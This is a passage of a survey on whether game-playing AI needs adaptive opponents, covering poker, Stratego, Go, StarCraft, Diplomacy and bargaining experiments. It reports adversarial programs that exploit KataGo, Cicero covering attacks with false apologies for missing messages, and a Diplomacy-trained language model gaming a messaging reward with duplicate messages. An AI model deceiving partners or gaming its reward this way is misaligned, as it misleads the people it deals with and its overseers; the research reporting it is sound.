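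All three programs beat strong people on average, but that doesn't establish that they were hard to exploit. The DeepStack team tested poker programs for exploitable weaknesses using a simple attacking program that estimates what its opponent might hold and picks the most profitable reply. Some of the best earlier programs lost more than three big blinds per hand to it, four times what they would have lost by folding every time. These programs had done well against each other in an annual competition, where no entrant was looking for such weaknesses. The same attacker could not make a profit against DeepStack, which suggests but does not prove that DeepStack is hard to exploit.

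In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster form of CFR on two-player limit hold'em, a smaller version of poker in which the bet sizes are fixed. After about two months on 4,800 processors, they had a strategy that a perfect opponent could beat by less than one thousandth of a big blind per hand, an edge too small for a person to detect reliably in a lifetime of play. In this game, self-play produced a strategy that was hard to exploit as well as strong, and the researchers could prove it because they could compute the best response exactly.

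### Do the learners need special opponents?

CFR is hard to apply in larger games, where a program can't visit every decision point and must rely on neural networks. The simplest alternative is a policy gradient method, which plays against a copy of its current policy and raises the probability of moves that did better than expected. Researchers distrusted this approach because it can cycle, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Many instead used methods that choose the training opponents more carefully. Fictitious play trains a best response to the average of all past versions, and double oracle trains one to an equilibrium mix of them. Each new response requires a full training run.

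Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether more complex methods, such as double oracle and fictitious play, outperform ordinary policy gradient methods. They ran seven algorithms more than 7,000 times on five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have up to 27 million decision points but are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Three ordinary policy gradient methods did best overall. In direct matches, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, one of the three beat the double-oracle method by 0.28 to 0.49 per game and the fictitious-play method by 0.09 to 0.30.

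These methods avoid cycling because they get a bonus for keeping their moves random and because each update can change the strategy only by a limited amount. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers set the bonus too low. They also warn that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one example of each rival approach, and that longer training might change the ranking. Their result supports simple self-play over elaborate self-play, but it has no bearing on training without opponents, because every method they tested had an opponent that changed during training.

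### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The poker programs solve the rest of the game during play, which would take far too much computation with that many arrangements.

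Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a program called Ataraxos from scratch on 163 million games against itself. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Training began with strong pressure towards random play and large updates, then reduced both together. Easing the pressure too slowly left the program weak, while easing it too fast made the program improve quickly but settle into predictable play that was often easy to exploit. The training would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices.

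The main test of Ataraxos was unusually useful because it gave a strong opponent the chance to look for weaknesses. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks ranked first, played it 20 times over three weeks. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could repeat any trick that worked, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

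DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, shows why these conditions matter. It won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but its opponents didn't know they were playing a program and had no reason to probe it. Most of the strongest players had also left the site by then. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won, including Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost at least $3 million and that it used over 30 times as many games, so more self-play did not make up for a weaker method.

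Niemeijer also played 100 games of Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side. He lost the first 50-game series by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws, to a version that chose its moves directly from the network. He lost the second by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, to a version that also searched ahead. Both versions arranged their pieces in the same way, so he began the second series with useful knowledge, but he lost it by a wider margin to an opponent that search had made stronger.

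A program that searches by playing against copies of itself can overfit to them. Before each move, Ataraxos guesses what the hidden pieces might be, plays out candidate moves with its own network on both sides, and shifts its strategy towards the moves that do well. A penalty keeps the new strategy close to the original network's. Full search raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 without search to 2218. When the penalty was removed, search lowered the rating to 1733. Sokota and colleagues attribute the fall to moves that exploited quirks in the network and failed against opponents without those quirks.

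Most of the Stratego program's strength was already in the networks that had learned by self-play, which beat three world champions at Barrage without any search. A separate network guesses the hidden pieces, and replacing its guesses with ones suited to a purely random opponent lowered the program's rating by about 70 Elo points. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which introduces a report by the technology site Ars Technica, calls this guessing network the program's key advantage, but the measurements don't support that emphasis.

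Zewe (2026) writes in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the system could be adapted to business negotiations or cybersecurity. Sokota and colleagues state more narrowly that the problem must allow "fast, accurate simulators". The rules of Stratego provide such a simulator, but a negotiation has no such rules.

### Generals.io

An even simpler form of self-play has worked in Generals.io, an online game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the area around their own territory and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. The agent always played against the current copy of itself, without using human games, and was rewarded only for the final result.

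Random players almost never capture a base on a full-sized map, so at first the agent would have had nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues started with the two bases only a few steps apart and widened the gap as the agent improved. For the public games, they used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. They suggest the average preserves responses to styles of play that the newest copy no longer faces. At the end of training, the averaged network was still 32 Elo points stronger than the newest copy.

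Straka and Schmid presented an earlier version of the work at an ICML 2026 workshop, reporting first place on a ladder of over 5,000 players. In the later, longer trial, the agent led all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Both knew they were playing a program, and the first had more than 250 games to find a weakness. The agent still lost about a quarter of those games. Even an excellent player should expect to lose some games when so much information is hidden, so this record doesn't show how exploitable the agent is.

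Straka's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* also describes a predecessor trained in several stages. Imitating 16,320 games by strong players took it to about 150th place on the ladder. Self-play then took it into the top 100, but it had only one very aggressive style, which good defenders could beat. Extra rewards for gaining land and army, together with a pool of three past versions as opponents, took it into the top 25. The later agent used no imitation, extra rewards or pool of past versions, yet did much better, thanks to a different network and a simulator that ran about 10,000 times faster. Those changes make the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that the predecessor's weakness came from too little practice rather than a lack of specialised opponents. By the time of Straka's account, the later agent had slipped to second place on the ladder, and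 other people were building on its published code.

### Copying a chess engine

Imitation stalled at 150th place in Generals.io because the recorded moves were only as good as the people who made them. Copying a superhuman teacher is more promising, and in chess, engines can serve as one. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Google DeepMind had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these evaluations, then played the move with the highest predicted value, without looking ahead. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

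This network learned from a fixed dataset and never played a game during training. It is the best counter-example in these games to the claim that strategic skill requires training against an opponent. But its data were much richer than a log of games, which records only one move per position. The engine supplied 15 billion values for 530 million positions, or about 28 per position, so the network could learn about alternative moves that an ordinary log leaves out.

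Producing those values took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor, largely spent simulating an opponent's moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish as a classical search program with a neural network to help judge positions. For each candidate move, such a search looks for the other side's best reply, then for the best answer to that reply, and so on. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the DeepMind work as distilling a search algorithm into a network. As with DeepStack, the network trained without an opponent, on data from a process that simulated one.

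Self-play can be the source too. The engine Leela Chess Zero learns from games against itself, using search to improve on its network's first choice of move and then training the network to imitate the better move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined one of its networks, which also plays at grandmaster level without search. A network can evidently store much of what search and self-play discover, whether it was trained as part of that process or only on the results.

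None of these results shows a student model overtaking its teacher. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale for computer engines. The student's 2895 comes from games against people on Lichess, so the ratings aren't directly comparable, but grandmaster level is well below the engines' level. Copying also requires a teacher that can evaluate any move on request, and nobody has an engine that can do this for every possible offer in a negotiation.

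### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to defeat it. The attacker played repeatedly against KataGo, which was frozen so that it did not learn during these games, and trained only on its own moves. When planning ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network freely but had no access to its weights. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

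A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this by leading KataGo into positions where it passed too early and lost under the scoring rules used in its training. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, and repeated the attack.

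The second attacker drew KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Against the version with the passing rule, the attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even at 10 million positions per move, the original KataGo lost 72% of its games. The attack also worked on other Go programs that the attacker had never played, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

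Amateurs could beat the attacker, even though it beat a program that defeats professionals. Go therefore has cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, even at a superhuman level. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade as players improved, in which case self-play would have led to safety without special effort.

Millions of games of self-play had not found the trap. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to discover, since a copy that finds one will win with it until the other side learns to defend. The remaining weaknesses are those that the copies rarely come across. The proofs that self-play leads to safety assume idealised versions with enough computation to cover the whole game, and KataGo's training falls far short of that. The attacker only had to find the mistakes of one frozen target, and it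 needed less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

The result is not unique to KataGo. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of Go games when AlphaZero played without search, and 65% when AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move.

### Training the weakness away

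KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by training the program on positions from the ring attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions against newly trained attackers. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added positions from the new attacks to the training. Another attacker, which used a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network when that network searched 65,536 positions per move.

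The repairs helped somewhat, in that the new attackers won less often than the original attacker had against an undefended KataGo. But each repair covered the known versions of the trap without teaching the program that surrounded rings in general can die. A human player can handle all of these positions easily. The researchers also tried a different network design, as well as repeated rounds of training in which attacker and defender each trained against the other's latest version, but new attackers defeated those programs too.

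The KataGo results only partly support training against adversaries. An opponent designed to exploit KataGo exposed a weakness that self-play had missed, so such opponents can provide information that self-play doesn't. But KataGo could still be exploited after several rounds of training on the weaknesses they exposed. Go has simple rules, perfect information and a clear winner, so it should be one of the easier domains for this kind of training.

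DeepMind had built dedicated attackers into the original training of AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II (Vinyals et al., 2019). AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, which put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained in a league of three types of agent. Main agents were trained to beat the whole league, "main exploiters" to beat only the current main agents, and "league exploiters" to find weaknesses shared across the league. Once a main exploiter won more than 70% of its games against the main agents, or ran out of time, the league kept a frozen copy for the main agents to practise against. The exploiter then restarted from the human-imitation stage to look for another weakness.

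In DeepMind's tests of AlphaStar, an agent trained by self-play alone earned almost the same rating as one that also trained against past versions. But the self-play agent won fewer than half its games against its toughest past version, while the other agent won about 70%. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players and won 61 of 90 games against strong opponents online, which made it excellent but not clearly superhuman. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent were stronger relative to the best humans in their games, and neither trained with exploiters. Exploiters may therefore matter more for fixing weaknesses than for raising average strength, though the games differ too much for a firm comparison.

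Training against copies of itself has been enough to make a program strong on average in all of these games except StarCraft, where nobody has shown that it wouldn't be enough. The programs faced human opponents only in testing. Safety against any opponent is well established only where researchers could calculate the best response to the program, as in limit hold'em. For Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent, the best evidence is a few hundred games against people who were free to adapt, and nobody has published an attack on either by a program trained to beat it. People had been playing against KataGo for about three years before a program trained to beat it found the ring attack.

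## Training experiments in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power shortly before the First World War. The board has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright. Each turn, the players write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. Units of equal strength block each other, so gaining ground usually takes support, and a support order has no effect unless it exactly matches the order it supports. If England supports a German fleet's move into Sweden but the fleet sails elsewhere, England has wasted that unit's turn. Players therefore need allies, but they can break their promises, and only one player can win outright.

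Many games end without an outright winner. Researchers then usually score each player as *C*² divided by the sum of all players' *C*², where *C* is a player's number of supply centres. If three players survive with 16, 10 and 8 centres, they score 61%, 24% and 15%. The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average about 14.3% each.

Diplomacy has more than two players, so self-play isn't guaranteed to produce a strategy that is safe against any opponent, even though the players' total score is fixed. Researchers study both no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and can signal only through their orders, and full-press Diplomacy, in which they negotiate before each turn.

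### Self-play without human data

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, the first no-press agent that learned without any human games. One of its neural networks predicts the players' final scores from a position, and another proposes plausible sets of orders. The proposals matter because a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal sets of orders in one turn.

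On each turn of a training game, DORA's proposal network picks out the 50 most likely sets of orders for each player, and its scoring network predicts the value of the resulting positions. DORA then uses regret matching, the rule behind the poker programs, to find an approximate equilibrium, which gives each set of orders a probability. It usually draws each player's orders using those probabilities. Training moves the proposal network towards the equilibrium probabilities and the scoring network towards the equilibrium's value.

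An agent that considered only the orders its network proposed would miss any strong reply the network left out. In one game, an earlier version of the agent was playing France and rated its position highly. Austria had more than four million legal sets of orders, only two of which would destroy a French army deep in its territory. The agent had considered neither, though human players saw them quickly. DORA therefore also varies its best proposals by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time, and keeps variations that do better against the current equilibrium.

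The researchers first tested DORA on France against Austria, a popular two-player variant that is zero-sum but keeps the huge number of possible orders. They invited five of the variant's best players on the website webDiplomacy, including the top-ranked one, and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked. DORA then scored 87% over 26 official games, or 78% after the researchers corrected for luck in its own random choices. It won all 13 games as Austria. As France, which players consider the much harder side, it scored 66% after the same correction.

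Next, the researchers froze DORA and trained other programs solely to beat it. A standard reinforcement learning method produced an exploiter that won 77.0% of its games. A stronger exploiter started from DORA's networks and kept most of its training method, but looked for a best response to the frozen agent instead of an equilibrium. It won 90.5% of its games, and still won 85.8% when DORA searched for extra orders during play. Top players with unlimited practice had not found a way to beat DORA consistently, but that was poor evidence that it was safe from exploitation. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that training an agent to beat a frozen opponent is easier than training one that is hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't have to keep its own choices unpredictable.

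In the full seven-player game, DORA faced SearchBot, an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another. The ± figures here and below are one standard error.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4% |
| DORA, main run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0% |
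| DORA, second run | DORA, main run | 3.2% ± 0.7% |

A lone SearchBot was almost wiped out among six DORAs, which would be surprising if DORA were simply the weaker player. The two runs of DORA used the same method with different random starting points, and each also did badly among copies of the other. Each run had probably settled on a different equilibrium, just as separate groups of drivers can settle on different sides of the road. A support order must exactly match the order it supports, so an agent that misjudges its neighbours' habits will waste many of its orders and get little help.

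Starting self-play from networks that imitate people made a large difference. The best agent of this kind scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, though only 3.2% against six DORAs. It reached its SearchBot score after 50,000 training updates. Further self-play made it worse against these human-like opponents, and its score fell to 34.3% after 100,000 updates and 28.4% after 300,000. In its training games, a fixed network that imitated people proposed the orders. When the researchers let that network change too, the agent scored 20.5% against SearchBots after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

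### Keeping self-play close to human play

One way to stop this drift is to penalise a learner for straying from human play. In 2022 Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues did this with a planning method called piKL, and Bakhtin and colleagues then built it into the self-play training of an agent called Diplodocus. The method starts with a human model *τ* that stays fixed throughout training. Each player *i* then chooses a policy *π*ᵢ to maximise

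*u*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) − *λ* · *D*(*π*ᵢ ‖ *τ*ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is the expected reward and *π*₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other players. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*π*ᵢ(*a*)/*τ*ᵢ(*a*)) over the actions *a* that the player's policy would choose. An action here is a full set of orders for one turn. The divergence is zero when the policy equals the human model and grows when the policy favours actions that people rarely choose. The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

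To find such policies, the algorithm simulates many rounds of the current turn. In round *t*, it gives each action a probability proportional to

exp{ [*Q*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*ᵢ(*a*)] / (*κ* + *λ*) }.

*Q*(*a*) is the average reward that the action would have earned against the other players' choices in earlier rounds, and *κ* shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Once *κ* is negligible, the expression simplifies to *τ*ᵢ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), so the algorithm multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's average reward.

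Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but A earns 0.20 on average and B earns 0.25. The probability of choosing B then depends on *λ* as follows.

| *λ* | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | Practically 100% |

A player with a large *λ* therefore behaves like the human model, while one with a small *λ* plays close to a best response to the others. A small *λ* also makes the player more willing to adopt unusual moves. If people choose one action a millionth as often as another, its payoff has to be about 0.14 higher for the player to choose both equally often at *λ* = 0.01, but only about 0.0014 higher at *λ* = 0.0001.

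All seven players update their policies in this way, so the opponents adapt to the learner, but the penalty keeps them near human habits. Diplodocus's training also varies *λ* at random among the simulated players, so that some imitate people closely and others give more weight to winning. Of the two versions trained, Diplodocus-High used *λ* values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1.

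In real games, Diplodocus plans as though the other players' *λ* could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chooses its own orders with *λ* = 0.0001. It therefore models the others as playing more like humans than it does. On the first turn it uses larger values, which keep its openings varied and closer to human ones.

To check the effect on training, Bakhtin and colleagues gave several agents the same planning method during play and varied only how they had learned. As training went on, Diplodocus-High scored much better against six human-like agents and remained good at predicting moves from human games it had not trained on. DORA and an agent that began from human play but trained without the penalty did far worse on both measures.

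### A tournament with people

The same researchers then ran a tournament that is the closest experiment in Diplomacy to a controlled test of whether a learner needs adaptive opponents. It compared both versions of Diplodocus with DORA and an agent called BRBot, all built on the same network design. BRBot was trained much like Diplodocus, except that the learner had *λ* = 0 and the six other players had a practically infinite *λ*. BRBot therefore learned an approximate best response to the human model, and its opponents never adapted to it.

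Each agent played 50 no-press games, each against six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included a program, but not which player it was, and all players were anonymous. The organisers paid participants by the hour rather than by results to discourage collusion. The contractor running the games mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so too early.

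| Agent | Other players during training | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies that adapt, with a penalty for unhuman play | 27% ± 4% | 1st |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some copies | 26% ± 4% | 3rd |
| BRBot | A nearly fixed human model | 23% ± 4% | 6th |
| DORA | Copies that adapt, with no human data | 13% ± 3% | 32nd |

The ranks cover the four agents and the 39 people who played at least five games. They are based on Elo ratings that adjust for the opponents' strength and for which power each player had, since some powers are easier to play.

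Bakhtin and colleagues warn that these results do not clearly show that Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot or the best people. Diplodocus-High scored 4 percentage points more than BRBot, with a standard error of nearly 6. The highest-ranked person scored 25% ± 6% over 13 games. There is better evidence that DORA is weaker than both bots. It scored 10 points less than BRBot and 14 less than Diplodocus-High, with a standard error of about 5 for each difference.

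DORA had trained against opponents that adapted to it but did no better than an average player. BRBot ranked above all but three of the 39 people without having trained against such opponents. An agent that practises against a good model of human play can apparently become very strong against people who can't study the agent over several games. For this kind of skill, knowing how people play mattered more than having opponents that adapt.

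The evidence that training against adaptive opponents helped comes mainly from games between programs. In 1,000 games per agent against a mixed group of eight others, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. However, five of the eight planned their moves with the same algorithm as Diplodocus. This may have helped Diplodocus, whose training opponents had used that algorithm too.

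BRBot plausibly falls short because the human model it trains against makes more serious blunders than real people do, and a best response learns to rely on them. It also learns to value positions as if everyone will keep blundering, which can mislead it when a position requires accurate play. According to the paper, Diplodocus avoids some of this because its simulated opponents are human-like but usually avoid the worst moves.

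Three expert players reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, though they disagreed about which one. One noted that BRBot signalled friendship to every other power at once, which was no more informative than signalling to none. Another found that BRBot's attempts to cooperate almost always gave the other player an advantage. The experts criticised DORA for attacking too many players at once and for not expecting them to retaliate. Two experts rated Diplodocus-Low very highly, but the third considered it very weak because it often abandoned its own territory.

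Diplodocus found new strategies even though it stayed close to human play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero (discussed in a later section), describes some of them in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

As Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game. This left its border with France weakly defended, but most French players did not attack because they saw a naval Germany as no threat. In another game, it gave up all of England's home territory, later won it back and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra himself now retreats more readily to defensible areas such as Scandinavia, though he still finds the full German opening too risky. The opening works only if France doesn't attack, so a French player who recognised it could attack the weak border. The tournament did not test this, because opponents were anonymous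 and could not learn an agent's habits from one game to the next.

### Cicero and the value of talk

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which plays full-press Diplomacy and negotiates in English. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

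Cicero's planning networks trained through self-play with a version of piKL, so their opponents adapted but stayed close to human play. Its language model instead learned from messages that people had sent in recorded games. On each turn, Cicero uses the board and the conversation to predict what the other players will do, then plans its own moves. The language model writes messages that fit the plan, and a filter blocks those that would harm Cicero's position.

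Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, examined how much of Cicero's success came from tactics and how much from talk. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Unlike the league's players, these people knew from the start that they faced a program. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. It is fairer to compare people and Cicero playing the same power. Cicero finished with more supply centres on average for all seven powers, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

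To isolate the effect of talk, Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with only copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary English messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The most successful type of message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Talk contributed little in these games, but Cicero is hard to persuade, so talk might matter more among people.

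The games with people tested persuasion more directly. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned moves, and the researchers recorded Cicero's plans too. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player adopted a suggested move that was not in that player's original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. Both attempted persuasion about equally often per message. The software that detected these attempts made mistakes and could not follow long discussions.

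Distrust may explain part of the gap. Players became good at recognising Cicero during a game, and they marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet by an automatic measure, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. Players also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to each other. People treated Cicero differently once they knew about it, but this did not cancel out its tactical advantage.

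Zijlstra's account in Dharna and colleagues suggests that Cicero's talk was still of some use. When Cicero planned to attack a player, the filter rejected all its honest messages, so it went silent. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. It had probably learned this excuse from the recorded games, where people often gave it after a silence. Players tended to accept the excuse and continue the alliance, but it stopped working if Cicero used it several times on the same person.

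Cicero was therefore better than people at the part of the game it had practised against adapting opponents, and worse at the part it had learned from recorded messages. This fits the view that negotiation needs practice against opponents but doesn't establish it, because Cicero's language model was small by current standards, with under 3 billion parameters, and the researchers did not compare it with one trained by negotiating.

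### Training language models on Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model with 235 billion parameters, by having it negotiate and play Diplomacy. They used software that lets language models play full games without fine-tuning, described in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). Training cost about $30,000. The model gained 1 point for each supply centre it took and lost 1 for each it gave up, with small bonuses for being ahead of its starting position and for sending messages.

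The researchers analysed two training runs. One improved, and the other stalled because the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. In the successful run, the model began sending duplicate messages, which earned 0.02 points each, and writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. A reward for sending messages does not measure whether they persuade anyone, and the researchers did not test the model against people. The experiment shows that such training is affordable, but not that it produces a better negotiator.

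Xu, Chai and colleagues (*DipLLM*, 2025) used a less resource-intensive method for no-press Diplomacy, in which the language model didn't play during its main training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. To generate positions for training, they had DipNet, an older agent that imitates people, play against itself. In each position, piKL searched for good orders and estimated their value, using DipNet as its model of human play. The language model then learned to reproduce these orders from a written description of the board, with more weight on those that the search valued highly.

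The model chooses orders for one unit at a time, given the orders it has already chosen for the others. Each unit has about 26 possible orders, so the model makes a series of small choices instead of one choice among an astronomical number of combinations. The highest score required both this change and fine-tuning. Against six copies of DipNet, the original model scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them one at a time. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.8% and 29.4%.

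In a group of five agents playing without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Against six copies of Cicero that did use search, DipLLM scored 16.7% without search, slightly above an equal share, and 20.2% with a small amount of search. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, which they infer from the hardware Cicero used. The estimate excludes the text used to train Llama and the human games used to train DipNet. The comparison covers only Cicero's tactics, since neither agent could talk, and DipLLM played no games against people.

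DipLLM learned from a fixed dataset, but the search used to produce that data had already simulated the players' responses to one another, as with the chess network that copied Stockfish. Xu and colleagues consider this reliance on other programs a limitation and suggest that the model could generate its own data through self-play.

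## Training experiments with language models in bargaining and word games

A full game of Diplomacy mixes tactics, alliances and talk, so it is hard to tell which part of an agent's training made it stronger. Smaller games are easier to experiment on, because researchers can change the rules or the opponent and keep the rest of the training the same.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the objects, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. After exchanging messages, each player secretly submits a list of the objects they want. If the two lists together include every object exactly once, each player scores the value of their share. Otherwise both score nothing.

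Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 4 points, each ball at 2 and the hats at nothing. Ben values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. If Ann takes the book and the balls and Ben takes the hats, she scores 10 and he scores 6. If she gives him one of the balls, they score 8 and 7.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, made three versions of this game by changing the reward. A player who scores *X* and whose partner scores *Y* receives *X* + *λY*, where *λ* is 0 in the original game, 1 in a fully cooperative version and −1 in a strictly competitive one.

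| Version | Ann keeps all the balls | Ann gives Ben one ball | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*λ* = 0) | Ann 10, Ben 6 | Ann 8, Ben 7 | 0 each |
| Cooperative (*λ* = 1) | 16 each | 15 each | 0 each |
| Strictly competitive (*λ* = −1) | Ann 4, Ben −4 | Ann 1, Ben −1 | 0 each |

In the strictly competitive version, Ben prefers no deal to either of these. He can always avoid a negative reward by claiming every object, since the lists then match only if Ann claims nothing. Ann can do the same, so the game is worth 0 to both players and neither needs to bargain.

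Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, the most capable model that outsiders could fine-tune at the time. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games with each other. The researchers kept each player's record of a game if that player scored above average, fine-tuned the model on those records, and repeated this up to ten times. They then had crowdworkers play 1,175 games with the models and paid the workers mainly according to the points they earned.

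| Version | Against a copy, before training | Against a copy, best after training | With people, before training | With people, best after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

When a model plays a copy of itself, the highest possible average score is 7.5 in the original game and 15 in the cooperative one. GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 without any training on the game.

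Self-play failed only in the strictly competitive version, even though that is the only version to which the guarantees for zero-sum games apply. Earlier agents that learned to communicate in cooperative games had often invented private codes that no person could follow, but here one appeared in the competitive game. The model learned to submit a list of what the other player should receive. Two copies doing this still produced matching lists, but about 95% of pilot games with people ended without a deal. Liao and colleagues blame a shortage of useful examples, because so few competitive games produced a deal with a positive reward that a handful of odd ones could dominate the training. The failure is therefore weak evidence about competition in general, especially since refusing to deal is already a safe strategy in this game.

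The successes are also weaker evidence of bargaining skill than the scores suggest. In the original game, the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13% to 77%. Among games that did end in a deal, the model's score with people did not rise with further training. Only 49% of games with people ended in a division where neither player could have done better without the other doing worse. The model had mostly learned to follow the rules, keep track of the objects and submit lists that matched what it had agreed to.

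The model could also have learned this from records. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3.5 on 300 recorded games between people, and it scored 4.8 with people before any self-play, about the same as the 4.9 from self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. In this game, adding practice against an opponent improved the score only a little over training on records alone.

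### Choosing an opponent of the right strength

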